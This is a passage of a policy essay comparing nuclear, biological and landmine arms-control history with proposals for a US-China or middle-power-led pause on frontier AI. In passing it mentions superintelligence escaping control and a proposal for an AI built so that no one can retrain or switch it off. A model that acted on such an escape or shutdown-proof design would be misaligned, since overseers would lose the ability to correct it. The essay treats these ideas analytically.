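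Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher to explain how opponents of a test ban used this uncertainty. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but digging the cavity secretly and keeping the radioactive material inside would have been difficult. Opponents treated any chance that this could work as sufficient reason to reject a ban. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with every new way of disguising a training run, and even a very good inspection system would not satisfy someone who demanded certainty.

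The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect. It needed no inspectors, and the final negotiations took less than two weeks. Radioactive fallout declined sharply, but the arms race continued. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb the following year.

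Washington and Beijing might find it easiest to agree to limit only the huge training runs that satellites can help find, leaving out small clusters and research. Such an agreement could slow the most expensive projects. But as with underground nuclear testing, developers would have a strong reason to put more effort into whatever remained legal, including algorithms that need less computing power.

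Starting in 1976, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing detection methods that became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley suggests that AI experts start similar work before governments are ready to negotiate, but in much shorter cycles. Despite the group's technical success, the treaty is still not in force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

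### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but allows work on vaccines and other defences. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because the United States could rely on nuclear weapons, so the country gave up little by joining.

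The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medical products. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. The most important evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

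Former Soviet scientists have said they believed the Americans were secretly continuing their own programme. Each side therefore suspected the other of hiding laboratories, and the convention gave neither a way to check.

This case should reduce confidence in whistleblowers. If just 10,000 people had each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of telling foreigners about the programme, the chance of a leak in the first year would have been above 99.99%. Yet no senior scientist defected for well over a decade. The state restricted travel, told many employees only what they needed to know and gave them a convincing cover story. A secret AI project could use the same methods to keep its staff quiet, but those methods would not hide its chips.

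From 1995 governments negotiated over adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. He thinks these disputes were harder to settle because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An AI agreement based only on promises would have the same weakness as the convention, because a determined violator could get ahead while governments that wanted to stop kept their promises.

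### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, asked the UN General Assembly to act against the spread of nuclear weapons. He withdrew his first proposal for lack of support but kept submitting new versions. In 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement under which nuclear states would not give their weapons to other states and states without them would not acquire any.

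Ireland proposed a simple formula for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but it could not make the great powers adopt it. For years, the United States considered a NATO nuclear force that would include West Germany, and the Soviet Union refused to accept such a force. Negotiations moved faster after the United States dropped the idea. The two countries then drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, and Ireland was the first to sign.

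The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them. All other members promised not to acquire any and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear materials. In return, they received a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. Many were reluctant to accept second-class status permanently, so the treaty initially ran for 25 years. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

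Some countries worried about the inspections they had to accept. Vaynman and Volpe report that in 1967 West German officials feared the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors to steal civilian nuclear technology. But they did not raise wider military risks, because the nuclear industry was largely separate from the armed forces. They also saw that proving West Germany had no bomb would give Moscow less reason to attack. A country that opened its AI data centres might reassure its rivals in the same way but would probably reveal much more.

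In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit their spread, as did American alliances and pressure. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq, a member, worked secretly on a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. After the Gulf War exposed that programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency gained wider powers to look for undeclared work in countries that agreed to them. Inspectors at declared AI data centres could also miss a hidden project elsewhere.

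The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is good evidence that two rival powers can work together to keep a technology from others, but much weaker evidence that they would limit themselves, because the United States and the Soviet Union both kept their weapons and built thousands more. A US–China pause would require the two leading countries to make the largest sacrifice. They might find it easier to agree that nobody else should build frontier AI, but other governments would then ask what they would get in return, as the non-nuclear states did.

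### Agreements without the great powers

Some governments have tried to ban weapons without waiting for the countries that mattered most. In 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited other states to return to Ottawa in a little over a year to sign a ban on antipersonnel landmines. Campaigners publicised the injuries that mines caused to civilians, and 122 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997. The United States wanted an exception for Korea and stayed out when the others refused. Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out too.

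The Ottawa Treaty bans its members from using, making, storing or transferring antipersonnel mines. It has no permanent inspectors, so members rely mainly on each other's reports, and campaigners publish their own checks. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. The treaty also seems to have influenced some countries that haven't joined. The United States stopped producing antipersonnel mines in 1997 and did not resume for more than two decades, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

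Russia's war against Ukraine also weakened the ban on anti-personnel mines. By early 2026, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had left the treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. Membership had denied them a cheap way to defend their borders that Russia still had. A middle power that restricted AI on its own could come under similar pressure if a hostile neighbour gained an obvious military advantage from AI.

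In 2017, 122 governments voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans members from making, possessing or threatening to use such weapons. More than 70 states have joined. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, and none has given up a warhead because of the treaty. Nuclear powers generally argue that they need the weapons to deter attacks. The treaty's supporters hope it will make the weapons less acceptable over time.

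The mine ban achieved more than the nuclear ban, largely because many of its members had mines to give up. Most armies could also replace mines with other weapons. The members of the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons, and the states that had them considered them essential. A ban on superintelligence that only middle powers joined would start in much the same position as the nuclear ban. Signing it would not commit the suppliers of chip-making machines and memory to withhold them unless its terms required it.

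### How AI differs

In most of these cases, governments owned the weapons and could order their employees to stop, but private companies build most frontier AI. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can design rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that companies will sometimes accept inspections. Vaynman and Volpe write that American chemical companies could have lost $600 million a year if shut out of regulated markets. But that treaty left most of their business legal, whereas a pause would stop AI companies from building their next main product.

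The civilian value of AI makes restraint harder for countries too. Atmospheric nuclear explosions and landmines had little peacetime use. Many people expect better AI models to produce medicines and economic growth, and a government that agreed to a pause would have to explain why its citizens should wait for them. Countries accepted nuclear inspections partly because they could keep nuclear power. An AI agreement could similarly leave existing models in use, but it could not offer the benefits of the next ones.

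Software is also harder to control than uranium. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, the security researcher Muhammad Amir argues that AI diplomats can copy the thresholds and crisis channels of nuclear arms control but not its enforcement. He says AI depends on data, algorithms, computing power and talent spread across the world. Algorithms are spread this widely, but advanced chips and large data centres are not. Amir cites Huawei's use of advanced Chinese-made chips as proof that controls only move capability elsewhere, but China's output of AI chips is still small compared with the American supply.

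The larger difference between nuclear agreements and an AI pause is that a violation of the pause would be harder to reverse. South Africa dismantled its six atomic bombs, and inspectors could account for the material. A developer can copy a model's weights onto ordinary storage devices, so nobody could be sure that a violator had deleted every copy. Inspectors would therefore have to stop a banned training run before it finished, whereas a country caught making bomb material can still surrender it. A fixed limit on training compute also weakens as algorithms improve, unlike a limit on the number of warheads.

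Unlike a nuclear weapon, a superintelligence might escape and act on its own, so a government that feared losing control of it would have a self-interested reason to stop. Fallout is a partial precedent. Atmospheric tests exposed the testing countries' own citizens to radiation, and public anger helped bring about the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. But the governments removed most of that danger by moving the tests underground. They might respond to AI accidents similarly, with rules that made development safer without slowing it.

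The Sverdlovsk accident killed Soviet citizens, but the biological weapons programme behind it continued for another decade because the government could hide the cause. A serious AI accident might therefore not lead to a pause, especially if only the country responsible knew what had happened. Nuclear fallout was also easy to measure, whereas experts still disagree about how likely anyone is to lose control of superintelligence.

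Finally, the potential advantage may be larger with AI than with earlier weapons. In their chapter for the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe say that agreements on AI are possible only if a secret lead would be short and the gains from cheating limited. Daley thinks that a country expecting a lasting, decisive lead would not even agree to declare its large training runs. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, write that countries are investing so heavily because AI could greatly increase a state's power. These arguments assume that AI inspections will be imperfect, which is more likely for a low cap than for a high one. They therefore do not necessarily contradict Coe and Vaynman's result that good enough inspections can overcome any temptation to cheat.

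### Few cases, chosen with hindsight

Five cases are too few to estimate the chance of an AI agreement. They are also not independent, because the United States and the Soviet Union took part in most of them and officials learned from earlier attempts. People can easily pick a case to suit their argument. Supporters of a pause can cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and opponents can cite the Soviet biological weapons programme. Either side could cite the test moratorium, depending on whether they consider three years without tests a long time.

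Studies of existing agreements can make cooperation look easier than it is. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), for example, draws lessons for AI from nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and from export controls, all of which governments managed to set up. Vaynman and Volpe reduce this problem by including failed negotiations and every weapons technology that meets their definition. But they judged for themselves how distinguishable each technology was, already knowing which ones had produced agreements.

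Lists of treaties can also make cooperation look rarer than it is. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) points out that states have often restrained themselves through agreements that were not legally binding, or without any formal agreement. If Washington and Beijing quietly avoided some kind of AI research because each saw the other avoiding it, a count of treaties would not include this restraint.

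Political conditions can also change faster than technology. Jane Vaynman argued in 2026 that uncertainty from a change of leader or from domestic unrest can make arms control possible (New Books Network, "Jane Vaynman, 'Enemies in Agreement'"). When Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF talks in November 1983, most observers would have had little reason to expect an agreement with intrusive inspections. But Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and he and Ronald Reagan signed one in December 1987. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

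## Proposals for middle powers to bring about a pause

Middle powers have more leverage over AI than they had over nuclear weapons, because the United States and China need their machines, chips and markets. The treaty banning nuclear weapons gave its members no means of putting pressure on the nuclear powers. Several groups have proposed ways for middle powers to use their leverage over AI to bring about a pause, or at least to protect themselves from the race. Each proposal eventually needs the agreement of the United States or China, but some could start long before then.

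### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power can ally itself with the United States or China, hope that its ally wins the race, and trust the winner to respect its independence. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this strategy the "Vassal's Wager".

The paper assumes that AI will eventually do most AI research itself. The country with the best AI would then improve it fastest, so its lead would grow until it could dominate everyone else. The race could end in such dominance, in humanity losing control of AI, or in a war started by a country that saw itself falling behind. The wager therefore succeeds only if the ally avoids such a war, keeps control of its AI, wins, and then behaves well. If it behaved badly, the weaker country could do nothing to stop it.

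Suppose a government estimates an 80% chance of avoiding war, an 80% chance that the winner keeps control, a 60% chance that its ally is the winner and a 70% chance that the ally then respects its independence. Multiplying these gives the wager about a 27% chance of success. The numbers are illustrative, and the wager could still be the best choice if the other options were even less likely to work. The argument is also weaker if progress stalls before AI can automate research, since AI alone would then not determine which countries had power.

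### A coalition with penalties

The AI safety company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI propose that middle powers form a coalition to stop every country, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. Members would accept inspections like those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. That treaty relies on the United States and China to lead, whereas the coalition would try to force them to join.

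Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and stop importing AI services from them. If a non-member continued dangerous research, members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would state in advance which research triggers which penalty. All members would act at the same time, so the target could not easily single one out for retaliation.

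In extreme cases, members would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves. The United Nations Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and Washington would hardly accept that a training run qualifies. France and India have nuclear weapons, but the plan's own proponents have described nuclear deterrence by middle powers as very shaky. The red lines would be vague, and a nuclear threat cannot be carried out in small steps.

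Under the plan, membership is meant to become more attractive as the coalition grows. Eventually, either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last one outside would face isolation. The coalition could therefore start without the consent of either superpower. But only Washington and Beijing can order their own developers to stop, so the plan ends either with their consent or in conflict.

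### Who could reach 20%

The agreement would take effect once its members together accounted for at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, countries could sign without taking on the burdens of a coalition too small to matter. The table uses rounded estimates for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Takes effect? |
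|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, India and Japan | 25% | 25% | Yes |
| EU, India, Japan, Brazil and Canada | 29% | 28% | Yes |
| EU, Japan, Brazil and Canada | 26% | 10% | No |
| India, Japan, Brazil and Canada | 11% | 22% | No |

The EU and India could bring the agreement into force on their own, but they would exceed the GDP threshold by only about 1.5 percentage points and would miss it if Italy stayed out. Japan, Brazil and Canada would widen the margin, but they could not replace either the EU or India. If India stayed out, the other four would fall just short of the population threshold even if Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria joined.

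The threshold does not measure control over chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply most of what advanced chip factories need, but they could not activate the agreement because together they have about 7% of the world's GDP and less than 3% of its population. The EU and India could activate it without the Netherlands, but would then have no lithography machines to withhold. An EU–India coalition would also control few of the advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services that MIRI's proposal relies on to contain countries outside an agreement.

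### One round of American retaliation

If the EU, India, Japan, Brazil and Canada brought the agreement into force without the United States, companies and hospitals in member countries would have to stop using American AI services. ASML would have to stop selling machines to TSMC, because Taiwan would also be a non-member. American developers would lose customers immediately, but their existing chips would keep working, and so would TSMC's existing machines for as long as TSMC could maintain them. At first, the members might well suffer more than the United States.

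Washington could then approach members separately, threatening each with tariffs and offering to restore its access to American models if it left. Canada would probably leave first. It sent about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024, and in June 2025 it dropped a tax on digital companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Japan might follow, because it depends on American forces for its defence.

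Brazil would be harder for the United States to pressure. Only about 12% of its exports go to the United States, and in 2025 its courts convicted former president Jair Bolsonaro despite Trump's 50% tariff, which was partly meant to stop the trial.

If Canada and Japan left, the coalition would still have about 23% of world GDP and 26% of world population. If India left, the coalition's share of population would fall far below 20%. Washington would therefore have the most reason to win over India. India withstood a 50% American tariff for months in 2025, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil, so Washington might have to offer it a great deal. The EU could also become divided. Its sanctions need the approval of all 27 governments, so one government that accepted an American offer could block the next penalty.

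Alex Amadori, who co-wrote the plan, concedes that the United States could tempt members away one at a time, and suggests very heavy penalties for leaving. But Canada trades far more with the United States than with the rest of the coalition, so its partners could hardly threaten it with anything worse than American tariffs. They would also have to punish a friendly country while under American pressure themselves.

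Amadori's better answer is that members must truly believe in the danger. Suppose that staying in the coalition costs Canada 2% of a year's GDP and raises the coalition's chance of stopping superintelligence by one percentage point. Canada should stay only if it values success at more than two years of its GDP. A government that expected extinction or the end of its independence would easily value success that highly, but one worried mainly about jobs or fraud would not.

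This belief would also have to spread quickly. If American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was a few years away, they might accept enormous economic damage to get it. Amadori agrees, and says this is why the plan includes a right to self-defence. In worse scenarios, he expects sanctions to slow the superpowers while middle powers become more serious about military deterrence. Middle powers would then be threatening the United States with force just after several members had given in to tariffs.

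### Staying strong and demanding guarantees

Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that middle powers work with the United States at first. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and warns that the country could come to produce, for example, 99% of world GDP. But the United States needs allies to stay ahead of China, and those allies could ask for continued access to frontier AI in return for their help.

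Allies could host data centres, use American models widely and buy large stakes in AI companies, so that the United States would harm itself by cutting them off. They would also need a credible alternative, which Forethought takes to mean being willing to sell chips and chip-making machines to China. Later, they could demand the ability to disable American data centres if the United States broke its promises.

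If the United States still seemed likely to dominate everyone, its allies would demand a pause or slowdown. Forethought thinks Washington might refuse, in which case the allies would demand that developers design superintelligence to reject any order to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than its allies, but it could not use the technology to conquer them.

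The guarantee would be binding only if no later president could retrain the system, switch it off or build a more powerful one without the restriction. Americans would have to permanently hand military and political power to an AI, which Forethought admits might seem insane to them. Allies would also find the guarantee very hard to verify. Inspecting the training would not be enough, because they would need to know whether people and other AI systems could ever defeat the restricted system.

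Middle powers could start building their strength now, but every guarantee would need American consent. Forethought urges them to make demands early, since their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead. They could begin by asking to see the instructions given to powerful models used by the American government.

This plan partly undermines the goal of a pause. Allies that financed American AI companies and hosted their data centres would speed up the race they might later want to stop. A government that had invested its citizens' pensions in those companies would also lose money if a pause reduced the companies' value.

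### A European deterrent

France and Britain have nuclear weapons, so a European-led coalition could threaten more than trade restrictions. Under one such plan, willing European countries would set up an international body to run most frontier computing at a few monitored sites. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could vote to switch the chips off. The coalition would invite the United States and China to join, and warn them that it might intervene if they automated AI research outside such an arrangement. If it did intervene, it would start with market restrictions and cyberattacks, and use missiles against data centres only as a last resort.

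France and Britain would first make their nuclear forces harder to destroy. France might, for example, reintroduce land-based missiles, which it gave up in the 1990s. According to the plan, these changes would deter the United States from answering a limited strike with nuclear weapons. But the British deterrent uses American-made Trident missiles that the United States helps to maintain, so Britain would struggle to sustain a threat against Washington. European governments also rely on American forces to deter Russia, and would risk losing that protection as soon as they made a serious threat.

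Europeans could prepare all of this without anyone's permission, but they would need American and Chinese consent for the shared computing sites, which they would try to obtain by threatening force. The author doubts that France would act before AI had automated much of AI research, which could be too late to prevent what the coalition fears, and is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

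### Specialising in one part of the supply chain

A country can try to become indispensable in one part of the AI industry instead of joining a large coalition. Chatham House advises governments to choose one or two areas where they are already strong and to block foreign takeovers of important companies. It regards Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind as a major strategic loss for Britain.

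Specialisation gives a country leverage, which it could use to support a pause or to get better access to AI. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by researchers, describes how countries could use it for a pause. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models, some with a particular model built into the hardware. As these replaced older chips, training would become harder, but people could still use existing AI. According to the article, such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training methods improve.

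The Netherlands and Germany could make a start by stopping exports of ASML's lithography machines and the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for them. This could limit new chip factories without American or Chinese consent. But the two countries could not decide what existing factories make or remove the millions of chips already in American and Chinese data centres, so the full plan would need both superpowers from the start. It would also need middle powers to give up sales, so a country that had specialised to get rich might be reluctant to take part.

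### Hosts, brokers and inspectors

Middle powers would take the least risk by helping the United States and China reach an agreement rather than trying to force one on them. *Can India bell the AI cat?* (Gopal and Manjunath) suggests Britain, Japan and India as mediators. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has told the UN that Britain wants to be an "honest broker" between the two powers. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model.

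As a precedent, Gopal and Manjunath cite eight non-aligned countries, including India, that proposed a compromise on nuclear testing in 1962. They say it led to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but this gives the eight too much credit, because the treaty left out the international commission of scientists they had proposed to examine suspicious events. The episode is better evidence that neutral countries can keep talks going and offer ideas that neither rival could easily propose itself.

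Neutral inspectors have worked in rivals' territory before. After the Korean War, officials from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia monitored whether either side was bringing in new weapons. The American-led command accused the communist side of obstructing them and ended inspections in the south in 1956. Inspectors from middle powers could similarly check AI data centres in the US and China only as long as both governments let them in.

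Using inspectors from neutral countries might make verification easier to accept, because an American company might prefer Swiss inspectors to Chinese ones. But China would be unlikely to regard Britain as neutral, since Britain shares intelligence with the United States, or India, since the two countries have a border dispute. Smaller countries such as Switzerland and Singapore might be more acceptable to both sides, but they would need to train many more experts.

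Middle powers could train inspectors and test inspection equipment now, without anyone's consent. They could not begin inspections until the United States and China had signed an agreement. This preparation would do little to persuade either country to pause, but it could save months if both became interested.

### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that middle powers can do little to restrain American and Chinese developers and should stop trying. He respects the coalition plan for its honest account of what success would require, but calls it an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps" under which members would gain a lot by defecting.

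He thinks milder measures are failing too. Rules such as the EU's AI Act worked best when officials could negotiate them quietly. Now that presidents and voters care about AI, a company that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the US government to threaten retaliation. The UN can't force a major power to accept limits either.

Leicht also believes that these efforts do harm. He thinks they let opponents in the United States dismiss AI safety as a European attempt to control American companies, and that safety advocates in middle powers lose influence when they ask their governments to use scarce leverage on a global cause. He would rather these advocates helped their governments defend against AI-enabled crime and attacks, protect their economies and avoid conflicts that AI could worsen. Leicht and Ball (2026) say in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete in adapting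 frontier AI to their own economies and governments. Leicht has also considered whether middle powers could build frontier models together, but told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that they probably won't.

Recent events partly support Leicht's argument. Trump told the UN in September that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, according to Gopal and Manjunath. But he has also rejected guardrails proposed by American companies, so foreign pressure cannot be the only reason for his resistance. Leicht says the coalition plan has not yet damaged the reputation of safety advocates in the United States, so that part of his argument is a prediction.

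According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil to join EU members in admitting to their markets only AI models that have passed safety tests and independent audits. A company could ignore one country more easily than all of them. The group could start without a superpower's consent, but Washington could still threaten its members one by one. The plan also would not amount to a pause, because a company could pass every test while training ever larger models.

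Acting together has some political support. In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the EU signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* reports that the leaders asked for mandatory testing, shared reports of serious incidents and a possible UN body to verify compliance. Norway and Finland led the effort, and Britain did not sign, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The signatories did not commit to trade restrictions or ask for a halt, so the declaration is weak evidence of whether they would accept the burdens of the coalition plan.

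Schwab and colleagues accept part of Leicht's criticism. They don't think individual middle powers can write binding treaties that constrain frontier developers, but they think these countries can build the practical systems such treaties would need. Governments could set up incident reporting and testing bodies before Washington and Beijing agree on anything. Those systems would also help protect a country's own citizens, which is what Leicht wants middle powers to focus on.

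Leicht says that if middle powers became much stronger by pursuing their own interests, they might again be able to influence how others develop frontier AI. He also admits that countries in the chip supply chain already have real leverage. He thinks using that leverage to halt AI would be economically suicidal, but that they might do it anyway if the next few years went badly enough for them.
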